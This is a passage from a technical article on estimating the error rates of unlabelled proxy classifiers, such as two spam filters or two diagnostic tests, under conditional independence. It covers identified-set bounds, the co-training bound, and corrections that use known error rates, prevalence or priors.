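Corrada-Emmanuel is right, though, that the formula fails under conditional independence. Suppose three conditionally independent classifiers each have s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and half the items are positive. Each pair agrees on 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 2 × 0.05 = 70% of items. The quantity under the root is 0.4, which has no rational square root, and the formula returns an error rate of 0.184 instead of 0.2. His test correctly detects that these classifiers do not have independent errors in the sense of Platanios and colleagues. The disagreement is about which assumption should be called "independence". Conditional independence seems the more natural choice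 for most proxies, because there is seldom a reason to expect a classifier to err equally often in both classes.

He makes a separate point about finite samples. Conditional independence normally describes the process that produces the labels, but his definition requires the covariance within each class to be exactly zero on the items at hand. Filter A catches 270 of the 300 spam messages and filter B catches 240, so their catches must overlap on exactly 216 messages. An independent process only makes 216 the expected overlap. Even with every total in the example held fixed, chance would produce exact independence in both classes only about one time in forty. If A had caught 271 spam messages, exact independence would be impossible, because the required overlap would be 216.8.

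The stricter definition has the advantage of not requiring the items to be random draws from a larger population, and its estimates concern the actual test. When it holds, Corrada-Emmanuel's formula for three classifiers gives two possible solutions, one of which is their exact accuracies. An irrational estimate from that formula also proves that the classifiers were not exactly independent on the test.

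But almost any real test would fail this check, even if the classifiers' errors came from independent processes. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that none of his experiments produced an exactly independent test and describes the square-root check as more interesting in theory than in practice. He also says it would be unfair to prefer his estimator to methods based on distributions just because it is exact under ideal conditions. The provider could not tell from an irrational estimate whether the dependence was large enough to matter.

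### Forms of positivity

The covariance formula shows why both classes must occur. If there is no spam, π(1 − π) is 0 and so is c, however good the filters are. Their labels then carry no information about sensitivity, which is undefined without positive items. A very rare class causes nearly the same problem because the covariance is close to 0. At 0.1% spam, it would be only 0.0005 for filters A and B.

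J must also differ from 0. If B's labels are unrelated to the truth, c is 0 however accurate A is, so comparing A with B gives no information about A. Egami and Shin require each proxy's J to stay some distance from 0 because their correction divides by it. The correction replaces each label, coded 1 or 0, with (label − f)/J, which averages 1 on positive items and 0 on negative ones. For filter B, a flag becomes 1.33 and a non-flag becomes −0.33. If J were 0.06 instead of 0.6, the two values would be about 17 apart, and the average would be very noisy.

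A small J also makes failures of conditional independence more serious. Suppose half of all mail is spam and two weak filters each have a J of 0.1. The formula gives c = 0.0025, so a covariance of 0.0025 within each class would double the total. Corrada-Emmanuel finds that, in his estimator for three classifiers, the error caused by dependence between two of them similarly grows as the J of the third approaches 0.

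Researchers often say that a classifier is "better than chance" without saying which of three conditions they mean. It could mean that J is above 0, that accuracy is above one half, or that the classifier is right more than half the time within each class. These three classifiers show the difference:

| Classifier | π | s | f | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
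| Flags very little | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Flags most items | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The automatic judge in the second row, from Collot and colleagues, has high accuracy and a positive J but misses 80% of the positives. The classifier in the third row has the highest J of the three but is wrong on most items. Being right more than half the time within each class implies both a positive J and an overall accuracy above 50%, but neither of those two conditions implies the other.

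The covariance formula needs only the condition on J, but majority voting requires independent errors and accuracy above 50% on each label, according to Corrada-Emmanuel. If three conditionally independent judges like the one in the second row voted, a majority would flag a true positive only 10.4% of the time, less often than any single judge would. An estimator could still learn their error rates from the labels, because each judge has a J well above 0.

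A one-sided detector never flags a negative item but may miss positive ones. A blocklist of known spam addresses works roughly this way. If f is 0 for two such lists, A and B, then every message B flags is spam. Under conditional independence, the share of those messages that A also flags is A's sensitivity. This requires every spam message to have some chance of appearing on each list.

Suppose that 40 of 100 spam messages come from addresses too new to be on either list. Of the other 60, list A flags 30, list B flags 40 and both flag 20, as independence within that group would predict. Because A flags 20 of the 40 messages that B flags, its sensitivity appears to be 0.5, but it has caught only 30 of the 100 spam messages. The flags give no sign of the 40 messages from new addresses. For a detector with f = 0, J equals s, so this case is ruled out by requiring J to be above 0 for every kind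 of positive item, not just on average.

### The mirror solution

Even with conditional independence and informative proxies, the labels alone cannot determine which class is which. Replace π with 1 − π and swap s and f for every proxy:

(π, s, f) → (1 − π, f, s)

Swapping the two classes exchanges the two terms in each formula for the positive rates and for the share that both proxies flag, so the totals do not change. The provider's table fits a mailbox with 30% spam and filters with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8. It fits a mailbox with 70% spam equally well if A flags 10% of spam and 90% of good mail, and B flags 20% of spam and 80% of good mail. The accuracies are then 0.1 and 0.2, so each error rate e has again become 1 − e.

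Adding more proxies does not eliminate the mirror solution. Corrada-Emmanuel proves that the labels of three exactly independent classifiers leave two solutions, the true one and its mirror. With only two proxies, many settings fit, and each has a mirror. The mirror changes the sign of every J, so requiring J to be above 0 excludes it. Egami and Shin need this condition for only one proxy, which they call an anchor. Parisi and colleagues instead assume that most of the classifiers are better than random. If two proxies have a positive covariance, knowing that J_A is above 0 is enough, because the product J_A J_B must be positive.

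Knowledge of prevalence can serve the same purpose. In Corrada-Emmanuel's income data, the rarer class is people who earn more than $50,000 a year, and he considers it reasonable to assume they will remain a minority in future samples. If the provider were confident that less than half the mail is spam, it could exclude the mirror at 70%. This wouldn't work if prevalence were exactly one half, since the mirror would then have the same prevalence.

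### What the data can refute

If both assumptions hold, c = π(1 − π)J_A J_B must be above 0, so a negative covariance contradicts the pair of assumptions. If the two filters kept the same positive rates but agreed on only 50% of messages, 11% of messages would be flagged by both, and c would be 0.11 − 0.1292 = −0.0192. Either one filter would have a negative J or the labels would be negatively dependent within at least one class, and the table does not show which. Since kappa has the same sign as c, the contradiction arises whenever the filters agree less often than chance would predict. In a small sample, a slightly negative value could also be due to sampling error.

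Every two-by-two table with a positive covariance c is consistent with the assumptions, however badly they fail in reality, so a positive covariance does not confirm them. One can always suppose that filter A is perfect and set π = p_A. B's sensitivity is then the share of A's flagged messages that B also flags, and its false positive rate is the share of A's unflagged messages that B flags. B's J is positive because c is, and conditional independence holds because A's label never varies within a class. The same construction works with B as the perfect filter.

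They can fail completely. A filter that flags 34% of messages at random has a J of 0, but two copies of it that make the same random choices would agree on every message and have a covariance of 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244, more than twice that of filters A and B.

Proxies can also track a shared target other than the truth. Parisi and colleagues analyse a *cartel*, a group of classifiers that try to match some other labelling of the items. The covariance between two members depends on how well they match that target, not the truth. Two spam filters could form a cartel without their makers intending it, if both were good at recognising bulk mail and their errors about bulk mail were independent. Their labels would then satisfy the covariance formula, with π and J describing bulk mail instead of spam. The table would look the same in either case, so the provider has to judge the assumption from how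 the filters work and what their makers trained them to detect.

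## Bounding each proxy's accuracy from a single dataset

Suppose the provider has examined how the two filters work and accepts conditional independence and positivity, but knows nothing else about the mail. Many combinations of prevalence and error rates still fit the table, but they form a simple shape and limit how inaccurate the filters can be.

### Two equations that link the filters

A filter's positive rate lies between its false positive rate and its sensitivity. Rearranging p_A = πs_A + (1 − π)f_A gives the distance to each:

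s_A − p_A = (1 − π)J_A

p_A − f_A = πJ_A

The same holds for B. Multiplying A's first distance by B's second gives π(1 − π)J_A J_B, which equals the covariance c under conditional independence. Multiplying A's second distance by B's first gives the same product. Therefore

(s_A − p_A)(p_B − f_B) = c

(p_A − f_A)(s_B − p_B) = c

With the true values, the left-hand sides are 0.56 × 0.18 and 0.24 × 0.42, and both equal 0.1008.

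The first equation relates A's sensitivity to B's false positive rate. Filter A flags only 60.5% of the messages that B flags. If A catches nearly all spam, many of B's flagged messages must be good mail, so a high s_A requires a high f_B. The second equation relates A's false positive rate to B's sensitivity in the same way. Neither equation relates s_A to f_A, so they can vary independently within limits.

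### The rectangle of solutions

The limits come from the fact that B's rates must lie between 0 and 1. Since f_B can't be negative, the first equation requires s_A to be at least p_A + c/p_B, which simplifies to P(A=1 | B=1), the share of B's flagged messages that A also flags. Since s_B can't exceed 1, the second equation requires f_A to be at most p_A − c/(1 − p_B), which is P(A=1 | B=0). For filter A this gives

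0.23/0.38 = 0.605 ≤ s_A ≤ 1

0 ≤ f_A ≤ 0.11/0.62 = 0.177

This also follows without the algebra. The messages that B flags are a mixture of spam and good mail, and so are the messages it lets through. Under conditional independence, A's flag rate on each group is a weighted average of s_A and f_A, so the observed rates, 0.605 on the flagged messages and 0.177 on the rest, must both lie between f_A and s_A.

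Every point in this rectangle fits the data, because choosing s_A and f_A fixes the prevalence at π = (p_A − f_A)/(s_A − f_A), and the two equations then determine f_B and s_B. Econometricians call the set of values consistent with the data and the assumptions the *identified set*, and call it *sharp* if it is the smallest such set (Obradović 2023, *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*). The rectangle is sharp, so narrowing it requires outside information. For example, knowing B's two error rates would reduce it to a point.

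Filter B has its own rectangle, with s_B between 0.676 and 1 and f_B between 0 and 0.227. Choosing a point in A's rectangle also fixes the point in B's. The four corners are:

| Corner | π | s_A | f_A | s_B | f_B | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is perfect | 0.340 | 1 | 0 | 0.676 | 0.227 | 1.000 | 0.740 |
| B is perfect | 0.380 | 0.605 | 0.177 | 1 | 0 | 0.740 | 1.000 |
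| Neither misses any spam | 0.198 | 1 | 0.177 | 1 | 0.227 | 0.858 | 0.818 |
| Neither flags good mail | 0.562 | 0.605 | 0 | 0.676 | 0 | 0.778 | 0.818 |

If neither filter misses any spam, all the spam is among the 230 messages that both flagged, and about 32 of those are good messages that both flagged by mistake. If neither filter flags good mail, the 490 messages that at least one filter flagged are all spam, and both filters missed about 72 more spam messages. Walter and Irwig list the assumption that neither test gives false positives among the published constraints for two tests. Researchers have used it to estimate the true number of disease cases from screening data.

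The prevalence falls when either s_A or f_A rises, so its extremes are at the last two corners. The provider can conclude that between 19.8% and 56.2% of the mail is spam. The true figure is 30%.

### What the rectangle says about accuracy

A's accuracy is a ratio of two linear functions of s_A when f_A is fixed, so it either only rises or only falls as s_A increases. The same is true when s_A is fixed and f_A varies. A's highest and lowest accuracies are therefore at corners, and the table shows that its accuracy is between 0.74 and 1. B's accuracy has the same range. The provider still can't tell which filter is better, because either could be the perfect one.

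The average of the two accuracies is bounded much more tightly than either accuracy alone, because if A's accuracy is close to 0.74, B's must be close to 1, and vice versa. The mean error is also a ratio of linear functions in each direction, so its limits, 0.13 and 0.202, occur at the corners. Before the provider made any assumptions, the upper limit was 0.87. The true mean error is 0.15.

The improvement comes entirely from a limit on shared errors. Among the messages that both filters flag, the share of good mail is largest at the corner where neither misses any spam. It equals the product of the two disagreement cells divided by the product of the two agreement cells:

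(0.11 × 0.15) / (0.23 × 0.51) = 0.141

The same figure is the largest possible share of spam among messages that neither filter flags. So if the assumptions hold, at least 86% of the shared verdicts in each group are correct. For a provider who wants to act only on messages where the filters agree, this bound could be more useful than the limits on either filter's accuracy.

The rectangle shrinks as the disagreement cells shrink. If the filters agreed on every message, it would shrink to the single point s_A = 1 and f_A = 0. The provider would then conclude that both filters are perfect, even if they were two copies of one bad filter.

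The rectangle is much less informative when one class is rare. At 1% spam, the same two filters jointly flag only 2.7% of the mail. A's sensitivity could then be anything from 0.13 to 1, and the prevalence anything from 0.7% to 82%. Most messages B flags are false alarms, so A's low flag rate on them is no evidence that A misses spam, but the provider cannot know this.

### Agreement as a lower bound on accuracy

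In the example, the lowest possible accuracy of each filter is 0.74, which is also the agreement rate. This holds more generally. Take one true class, and let α and β be the shares of its items that A and B label correctly. Under conditional independence they agree on αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β) of those items. Subtracting this from α leaves (2α − 1)(1 − β), which can't be negative if α is at least one half. Weighting the two classes by their shares gives

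accuracy of A − a = π(2s_A − 1)(1 − s_B) + (1 − π)(1 − 2f_A)f_B

If A is right at least half the time in each class, both terms are zero or positive, so A's accuracy is at least the agreement rate. With the true values, the terms are 0.048 and 0.112, so the agreement rate is 0.16 below A's accuracy.

The proof holds for any accuracy of B. An inaccurate B would only lower the agreement rate and make the bound less useful. If B is perfect, both terms are zero and the bound is exact, so no higher bound is possible from agreement alone.

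A positive J is not enough for this result. Suppose half the items are positive, neither proxy ever gives a false positive, and the sensitivities are 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, so both have a positive J. Both proxies flag 16% of the items and neither flags 56%, so they agree on 72%. A's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 70%, which is below the agreement rate. This happens because A misses more than half of the positives, so the positives that both proxies miss add more to agreement than the positives that only B misses take away.

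Sometimes the provider can check the condition from the table. Every point in A's rectangle has a sensitivity of at least 0.605 and a false positive rate of at most 0.177, so A must be right more than half the time in each class. In general, it is enough for P(A=1 | B=1) to be above one half and P(A=1 | B=0) to be below one half. The proxies with sensitivities of 0.4 and 0.8 fail this check because A flags only 40% of the items that B flags.

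The two filters also fail it when 1% of messages are spam. They still agree on 74% of messages, and A's true accuracy is still 0.9, but the table is also consistent with an accuracy of 0.28 for A. Quoting the agreement rate as a minimum accuracy in such a case relies on an extra assumption about A.

### Scores and repeated labels

More detailed outputs from two proxies generally do not remove the ambiguity. Hall and Zhou (2003), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Component Distributions in a Multivariate Mixture*, studied medical tests that can return any numerical result, so the unknowns are entire distributions of results among sick and healthy patients. They proved that two conditionally independent tests generally leave a "two-parameter continuum of solutions", with as many undetermined quantities as two yes-or-no labels leave. Three such tests leave a single solution, apart from its mirror,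 provided that every pair of tests is correlated.

The limits on those two quantities do depend on the detail. In *Partial identification of finite mixtures in econometric models*, Henry, Kitamura and Salanié (2014) derived the sharp limits for outcomes that come from two hidden groups. Their derivation requires a second variable that changes the mix of the groups but not the distribution of outcomes within either group. Here the outcome is A's label and the second variable is B's label. The mail that B flags has a higher share of spam than the mail it lets through, but A flags spam at the same rate in both, and likewise legitimate mail. The paper's solution is two separate intervals, which for yes-or-no labels are the sides of the rectangle.

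Henry and colleagues also show that the solution set gets smaller as the second variable separates the groups more sharply. Suppose filter B gave each message a score instead of a flag, and A flagged 85 of the 100 messages with the highest scores. If A's labels are independent of B's scores within each class, then s_A must be at least 0.85, apart from sampling error. The lowest-scoring messages would tighten the upper bound on f_A in the same way. If the most extreme scores occur only in one class, the set can shrink to a point. *Inference on two component mixtures under tail restrictions* (2021) develops estimates from two measurements under conditions of this kind. If both filters gave scores with several levels, the assumptions would also be easier to refute, because the table of joint scores may not fit any mixture of two classes.

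Corrada-Emmanuel treats the solutions of such equations as geometric objects. For two independent classifiers, the solutions form a surface. He defines independence in terms of exact counts, so on a finite test only the points on that surface that correspond to whole numbers of messages would qualify as solutions.

The rectangle also gets smaller if both labels come from the same source. When one classifier labels every item twice at random, both labels have the same s and f, and the two equations become one:

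(s − p)(p − f) = c

The solutions then form a curve. Suppose a classifier with filter A's error rates labels the mail twice and its errors are independent within each class. It flags 34% of the messages each time and 25% both times, so c is 0.1344. Its sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.735 to 1 and the prevalence from 0.236 to 0.462, but its accuracy must be between 0.878 and 0.900. Madani and colleagues' co-validation formula gives this upper limit for a disagreement rate of 0.18.

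*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proves that, for repeated judgments by language models, a unique solution requires at least three judgments per item and a J above 0. The proof assumes conditional independence. Repeated answers from one model may well violate this assumption, because a message that misleads the model once is likely to mislead it again.

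### The co-training bound

The same reasoning can guide classifier training. In *co-training*, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, each item has two descriptions, or views, and two classifiers each use a different view. To decide whether a phrase refers to a person, an organisation or a place, one classifier could use the phrase itself and the other the surrounding words. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) bounds each classifier's error by how often the two disagree on unlabelled items.

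Their theorem assumes that the items are independent draws from one population and that the two views are conditionally independent given the true label. It allows any number k of possible labels, and it allows a classifier to abstain. For each label i, take the items that the second classifier labels i and on which the first does not abstain. Let n_i be the number of these items and d_i the share to which the first classifier gives some label other than i. The allowance for sampling error is

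ε_i = √( [(b_1 + b_2) ln 2 + ln(2k/δ)] / (2n_i) )

where b_1 and b_2 are the lengths of the two classifiers' rules in bits and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Then define

γ_i = 1 − 2d_i − 2ε_i

With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every pair of rules at once. If γ_i is above 0 for every label, then the first classifier's most frequent label is different for each true class. Its error rate on the class for which i is the most frequent label, counting only items on which it does not abstain, is at most

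(d_i + ε_i) / γ_i

The theorem does not require J to be above 0, so the classifier may have swapped the class names. With two labels, this is the mirror solution again. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest using a small labelled sample to match the names to the classes.

The proof first shows that, among the items the second classifier labels i, at least a fraction γ_i belong to the matching class. By conditional independence, the first classifier errs on those items at its usual rate for that class. That error rate times γ_i therefore can't exceed the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on items the second labels i. If they disagree on 5% of the items with each label and the sample is very large, the bound on the first classifier's error rate for each class is 0.05/0.90, or about 5.6%.

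For the two spam filters, the bound is weak even with unlimited data. It limits A's false positive rate to 0.177/0.645 = 0.275 and the share of spam that A misses to 0.395/0.211, which is above 1 and therefore useless. The rectangle gives tighter limits of 0.177 and 0.395, the numerators of those fractions.

The division by γ_i is unnecessary. When every γ_i is above 0, the first classifier gives label i to more than half of the matching class and to less than half of every other class. The rate at which it doesn't give label i is therefore lowest in the matching class. d_i estimates an average of that rate over several classes, so the error rate can't exceed d_i + ε_i, for any number of labels. The condition that every γ_i is above 0 also matters for the agreement bound, because with two labels it implies, up to the mirror, that the first classifier is right more than half the time in each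 class.

The theorem adds to the rectangle a guarantee that covers rules chosen after looking at the unlabelled data. A learner can search many pairs of rules for a pair that agrees well, and the rule lengths in ε_i account for the risk of finding agreement by luck. With two labels, δ = 0.05 and rules of 100 bits each, 380 items give an ε_i of 0.43, which is far too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 28,600 items for each label. For two fixed filters not selected for their agreement, the rule lengths drop out and 380 items give an ε_i of 0.076.

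Abstention is useful because the bound covers only the items that a classifier labels. A rule that recognises a few phrases with near certainty can therefore have a very low error bound. If it had to guess on all other items, its overall error would be close to one half, which would hide its high accuracy on those phrases.

Dasgupta and colleagues say that conditional independence is at best approximately true in practice, and they propose future work on bounds that tolerate a small amount of dependence. In 2004 Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced independence with a much weaker condition, which they call expansion, and proved that repeated co-training succeeds under this condition if the learning algorithm for each view is strong enough. Their result concerns whether training will produce a good classifier, so it doesn't bound the error of the mail provider's two existing filters.

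## Extra information that yields a single estimate

Two independent facts or assumptions from outside the provider's table are enough to reduce filter A's rectangle to a single point. Walter and Irwig list several pairs that researchers have used. All the methods below still assume conditional independence and require J > 0, but they differ in what else the provider must know or assume.

### Known error rates for one proxy

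Suppose the maker of filter B has tested it on labelled mail and reports a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. The two equations that link the filters then give A's error rates directly:

s_A = p_A + c / (p_B − f_B)

f_A = p_A − c / (s_B − p_B)

In the example, s_A = 0.34 + 0.1008/0.18 = 0.9 and f_A = 0.34 − 0.1008/0.42 = 0.1. The prevalence follows from B alone, as π = (p_B − f_B)/J_B = 0.18/0.6 = 0.3.

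Gart and Buck published this correction in 1966, and Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) gave a version that uses patient counts. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived it again in full and showed that the three versions are equivalent. In Sherwin's worked example, 50 of 110 patients test positive on a reference test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. A new test agrees on 38 of those 50 and on 48 of the other 60. If the reference test is treated as error-free, the new test has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.80, and the correction raises these to 0.91 and 0.86.

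Sherwin then keeps the same counts but gives the reference a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90, and reports a corrected specificity of 1.00. The formula gives 1.015. The reference flags 38 of the 50 patients that the new test flags, or 76%. Under conditional independence, the reference's sensitivity must be at least 0.76, so 0.75 lies just outside its rectangle. The excess over 1 is small enough to be sampling error, but rounding to 1.00 hides a sign that the assumptions may be wrong.

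Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, found more serious failures at low prevalence. In their simulations, the average estimated sensitivity was over four trillion when prevalence was 1% or 2%, because the formula divides by p_B − f_B, which is close to zero when there are few true positives. The correction was accurate when the tests were conditionally independent and both classes were common, although they recommend more than 200 patients if the new test is better than the reference.

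They also applied it to real dental data, with visual inspection as the reference. Earlier studies had put the sensitivity of inspection for early tooth decay at 0.796, but the examiner found early decay in 92% of the teeth. If a test's J is above 0, its positive rate can't exceed its sensitivity. Here it did, so the estimated prevalence was 1.2. The same calculation gave a laser device a specificity of 0.04, compared with 0.81 before correction. A specificity of 0.04 is possible, so a reader who didn't see the prevalence might not notice the problem. For deeper decay, which was rare, two devices had estimated sensitivities of 1.04 and 1.09.

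Small errors in the assumed rates can change the estimate greatly. If the provider assumes B's false positive rate is 0.19 when it is actually 0.20, A's estimated sensitivity falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. At 1% spam, the same mistake lowers it from 0.90 to 0.405, and assuming a rate of 0.205 would produce an impossible estimate of 4.86. B's maker probably measured its error rates on different mail, so a discrepancy of one percentage point would be unsurprising. Joseph and Gyorkos note in *Inferences for Likelihood Ratios* that the error rates of an imperfect reference are rarely known exactly.

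Even correct error rates for B do not help if conditional independence fails. Obradović examined BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 antigen test that had missed 15.4% of the patients who tested positive by PCR, the laboratory reference. PCR also misses infections, and Obradović assumed it had 90% sensitivity and no false positives. When f_B is 0, the correction for s_A reduces to P(A=1 | B=1), so it would leave the antigen test's miss rate at 15.4%. Without assuming independence, Obradović estimated a true miss rate between 20% and 23.9%.

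The two results conflict because the antigen test found few of the infections that PCR missed. Under conditional independence, it should have caught 84.6% of them, the same share as it caught of the infections PCR detected. Obradović's lower limit of 20% implies that the antigen test caught at most about 39%. The estimates are therefore inconsistent with assuming both independence and the given PCR error rates. In the correction, this would show up only as a negative value for f_A.

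Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also tested a correction that they attribute to Hermann Brenner, and it did worse than no correction. Sherwin suspects that they misread Brenner's equations, which calculate a test's apparent error rates from its true ones. The algebra supports this suspicion, because the equations add B's errors a second time when used as a correction. For the two filters, they would lower A's sensitivity from an apparent 0.605 to 0.48, when the true value is 0.9.

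### Known prevalence

A provider who knows the prevalence can divide it out of the covariance:

J_A J_B = c / [π(1 − π)] = 0.1008 / 0.21 = 0.48

This fixes only the product, so either A or B could be the better filter. If the prevalence is known, four unknowns remain but there are only three observed numbers. The remaining solutions form a line segment across the rectangle.

The accuracy of A at each point on the segment is

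accuracy of A = πp_A + (1 − π)(1 − p_A) + 2π(1 − π)J_A

The first two terms sum to 0.564, the accuracy of a filter that flags 34% of messages at random. The last term, 0.42 J_A, is the improvement over random flagging. Since s_A and s_B can't exceed 1, J_A is at most 0.66/0.7 = 0.943 and J_B is at most 0.62/0.7 = 0.886. Since J_A × J_B = 0.48, J_A must also be at least 0.542 and J_B at least 0.509. A's accuracy is therefore between 0.79 and 0.96, and B's is between 0.76 and 0.92.

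Without conditional independence, the same prevalence allowed accuracies as low as 0.36 for A and 0.32 for B. Adding that assumption does not change the upper limits, but it restricts the average of the two accuracies to between 0.847 and 0.861. The true average is 0.85. This range may be enough if the provider only wants to know how good the filters are overall.

To get separate estimates, the provider could assume that both filters have the same J, which would be √0.48 = 0.693. The estimated accuracies are then 0.855 for A and 0.839 for B, against true values of 0.9 and 0.8. The ranking is correct only by luck. With equal J, the difference in estimated accuracy is (1 − 2π)(p_B − p_A), so whenever spam is in the minority, the filter that flags fewer messages gets the higher estimate.

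The prevalence must also describe the items that the proxies labelled. A published disease rate usually refers to the general population, while people who take a diagnostic test often have symptoms. Any prevalence between 0.198 and 0.562 fits the table, so the table can reveal only large errors. When a class is rare, even a small absolute error in the prevalence can greatly distort the estimates. If the provider believed 2% of mail was spam when the true figure was 1%, the estimated product J_A J_B would be 0.24 instead of 0.48.

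Walter and Irwig point out that when prevalence is low, one can approximate a test's false positive rate without knowing its sensitivity. At 1% spam, for example, filter A flags 10.8% of messages, which is close to its false positive rate of 10%. This approximation does not require a second filter, but it gives no information about how much spam A catches.

Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, combine known class frequencies with a further assumption, that a classifier errs equally often in both classes. A single classifier is then enough:

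accuracy of A = (1 − π − p_A) / (1 − 2π)

For filter A this is (0.7 − 0.34)/0.4 = 0.9, and for B (0.7 − 0.38)/0.4 = 0.8. Donmez and colleagues simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.75 and obtained estimates of 0.66 from 100 items, 0.81 from 250 and 0.77 from 500. They also show that estimating the accuracies of several conditionally independent classifiers together is more precise than estimating each one separately.

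The formula depends heavily on the error rate being the same in both classes. With 30% spam, it would assign an accuracy of 1.75 to a filter that never flagged anything. It can also return negative values. For such cases, Donmez and colleagues recommend a more general model with separate error rates for each class. Even with a known prevalence, that model has too many unknowns for one or two yes-or-no classifiers, and with two it again gives the line segment.

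### Equal errors in both classes

If both filters err equally often on spam and good mail, the provider does not need to know the prevalence. Each filter then has only one error rate, which leaves three unknowns for the three observed numbers. Substituting s = 1 − e and f = e into the formula for the positive rate gives

1 − 2p_A = (1 − 2π)(1 − 2e_A)

and likewise for B. The agreement identity becomes

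2a − 1 = (1 − 2e_A)(1 − 2e_B)

Multiplying the agreement equation by A's equation and dividing by B's leaves

(1 − 2e_A)² = (2a − 1)(2p_A − 1) / (2p_B − 1)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so e_A = 0.1. Swapping the filters gives 0.48 × 0.24/0.32 = 0.36, whose square root is 0.6, so e_B = 0.2. A's positive rate then gives 1 − 2π = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, so π = 0.3. The positive rates and the agreement rate are therefore enough to recover e_A, e_B and π. As before, taking the positive square root excludes the mirror solution.

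This has the same form as Platanios and colleagues' formula for three classifiers, with an imaginary filter that never flags anything as the third classifier. This filter agrees with A at rate 1 − p_A and with B at rate 1 − p_B, and its error rate is the prevalence.

The method fails when the classes are equally common. At π = 0.5, both positive rates are 0.5 regardless of the error rates, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Only the product (1 − 2e_A)(1 − 2e_B) is still known.

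It is already unreliable near that point. If 48% of the mail were spam, the provider would expect A to flag 484 of 1,000 messages and B to flag 488, with agreement still at 74%. Suppose A flagged 490 instead, well within chance variation, and the other two figures stayed the same. The estimated error rates would be 0.18 for A and 0.12 for B, so six extra flags would reverse the ranking. If the two positive rates fell on opposite sides of one half, the formula would require the square root of a negative number.

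Unequal errors can cause larger mistakes without any such warning. Let A be the same filter as before, but give B a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1, with 30% spam. The provider would observe p_A = 0.34, p_B = 0.25 and a = 0.748, and the results would be:

| | True value | Estimate assuming equal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy of B | 0.81 | 0.94 |
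| Prevalence | 0.30 | 0.22 |

All three estimates look reasonable, but the worse filter, B, appears to be much better than the other. B flags few messages because it misses a lot of spam, but under the formula a low positive rate can only mean few errors or little spam. Developers often set a classifier's threshold to favour one kind of error over the other. A mail filter, for example, might let some spam through to avoid losing good mail, and the assumption of equal errors would be a poor one for it.

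Chinn and Burney, whose method Walter and Irwig describe, make a stronger assumption: both proxies share one error rate, which is the same in both classes. The agreement rate alone then gives

e = ½ [1 − √(2a − 1)]

For the filters this is 0.154, the same as the lower limit from co-validation. It still works at π = 0.5. The assumption implies that the filters have the same expected positive rate, which the provider can check. A alone flagged 110 messages and B alone flagged 150. If the expected rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so the provider should reject the assumption for these filters.

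### No false positives

Some proxies almost never give a false positive. A stool examination counts as positive only if the examiner sees the parasite under a microscope, and a blocklist flags only known spam addresses. If f_A and f_B are both 0, then p_A = πs_A, p_B = πs_B and P(both positive) = πs_A s_B. Dividing these equations by one another gives

s_A = P(both positive) / p_B = P(A=1 | B=1)

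s_B = P(both positive) / p_A = P(B=1 | A=1)

π = p_A p_B / P(both positive)

Ecologists call this calculation *capture–recapture* and use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. The marked share of the second batch estimates what share of all the fish they caught the first time. In 1978, Judith Goldberg and Janet Wittes applied the same method to breast cancer screening, with mammography and physical examination as the two catches, to estimate how many cancers both examinations missed. Staquet and colleagues also gave formulas for two tests with perfect specificity.

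The assumption is false for the two filters. If the provider made it anyway, the formulas would give the corner of the rectangle at which neither filter flags good mail, with a sensitivity of 0.605 for A and a prevalence of 0.562. The provider would believe there were 562 spam messages when there were 300, and would rank B above A.

The provider cannot detect this error from the table. The estimates are between 0 and 1 whenever the covariance is positive, so they don't include the impossible values that reveal a badly described reference test.

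When a class is rare, even a very low false positive rate badly skews estimates that assume there are no false positives. Suppose 1% of mail is spam, and two blocklists have sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.6 and wrongly flag one good message in 200. About half of each list's flags are false positives. The two lists rarely flag the same good message, so a much smaller share of their flags overlap than if neither had false positives. The estimated prevalence is therefore 3.6% instead of 1%, and the first list's estimated sensitivity is 0.28 instead of 0.5.

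Spam that neither list can detect causes the opposite error, making the estimate too low. For the earlier pair of blocklists that both missed spam from new addresses, the formula would estimate 60 spam messages (30 × 40/20) when there were 100. A provider who suspects both problems can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Prior distributions in place of fixed values

Each of the methods so far treats something uncertain as if it were exactly known. A Bayesian analysis replaces the fixed value with a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each possible value is before the data arrive. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed counts. For the 1,000 messages,

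posterior ∝ prior × q_11^230 × q_10^110 × q_01^150 × q_00^510

where q_11 = πs_A s_B + (1 − π)f_A f_B is the probability that both filters flag a message, and the other q's are the probabilities of the other three cells. The *posterior distribution* covers all five unknowns at once.

Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, point out that fixing a value is itself a prior, with all the probability on one point. They developed the Bayesian method for two tests and applied it to 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Each refugee had a blood test (serology) and a stool examination for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm:

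| | Stool positive | Stool negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Serology positive** | 38 | 87 |
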